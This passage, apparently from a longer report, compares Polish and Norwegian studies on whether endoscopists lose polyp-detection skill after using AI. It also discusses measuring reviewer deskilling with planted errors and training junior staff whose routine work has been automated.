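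The study was observational and every centre adopted AI, so there was no comparison group without it. Something other than AI may therefore explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to treat patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. However, the fall was largest in centres that started with high rates, and some of those rates may have been high by chance and then returned to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

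*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no such loss in a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
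| Examinations compared | Before AI, and without AI while doctors used it on other days | Before AI, and after its removal |
| What counted as a finding | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Inexperienced doctors | Not studied | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

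Both Norwegian intervals exclude an effect as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different things. A loss confined to very small polyps would not show up in the Norwegian figures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors no longer have AI at all. The experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the system, since their results did not improve while they had it.

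Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Over that time, doctors may have improved for other reasons, which could have masked a loss of skill. The evidence, all from one visual task, shows that a loss of skill is possible but doesn't establish that it is usual.

The Polish doctors already did some of their work without AI, which is the usual advice. They did 47% of their examinations without it in the second period, and detection in those examinations was still lower than before. If AI caused the fall, alternating days with and without AI did not prevent it, and a longer period without AI might work better.

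An organisation can measure whether its reviewers are losing skill by planting errors in work they do without the system's help, before it introduces the system and at intervals afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 290 planted errors in each period. A department could plant that many for its reviewers as a group, but probably not for each person.

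### Training people whose practice work is gone

Junior staff have a different problem, because they have not yet developed the skill. In an October 2026 opinion article in Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India points out that credit analysts and claims specialists used to develop judgement by doing the work, making mistakes and being corrected. Companies often automate this junior work first, although they need experienced people to oversee the automation. The article gives no data, but its argument follows from the conditions for intuition, since juniors who do not do the work get neither practice nor feedback.

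Using AI during training does not necessarily replace that practice. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and 39.5% while they had it. When they went back to working without it, their results were not significantly better than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The doctors apparently learned little from using the tool, though some did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality, but this retrospective study covered only six endoscopists.

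The Business Today article recommends rotating juniors through hands-on work, having them review cases alongside AI, and giving them libraries of cases with planted errors. Rotation alone may teach them too slowly. A hypothetical clerk who drafts 500 approvals a month and gets 2% wrong makes ten errors a month, or 240 in two years, and learns from those that somebody corrects. A junior who drafts approvals only one day a week would make about two errors a month and need ten years to make 240.

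With a library of past errors, she could study 20 a month, or 240 a year. The library should also include correct drafts, some of which look suspicious, or she will learn to reject everything. She should decide on each case before seeing the answer, and then see it immediately. She would still miss some of what the old job taught, such as what suppliers are like on the phone and which explanations turn out to be false. To learn these things, she needs to handle some real invoices from start to finish, with an experienced colleague who has time to correct her.
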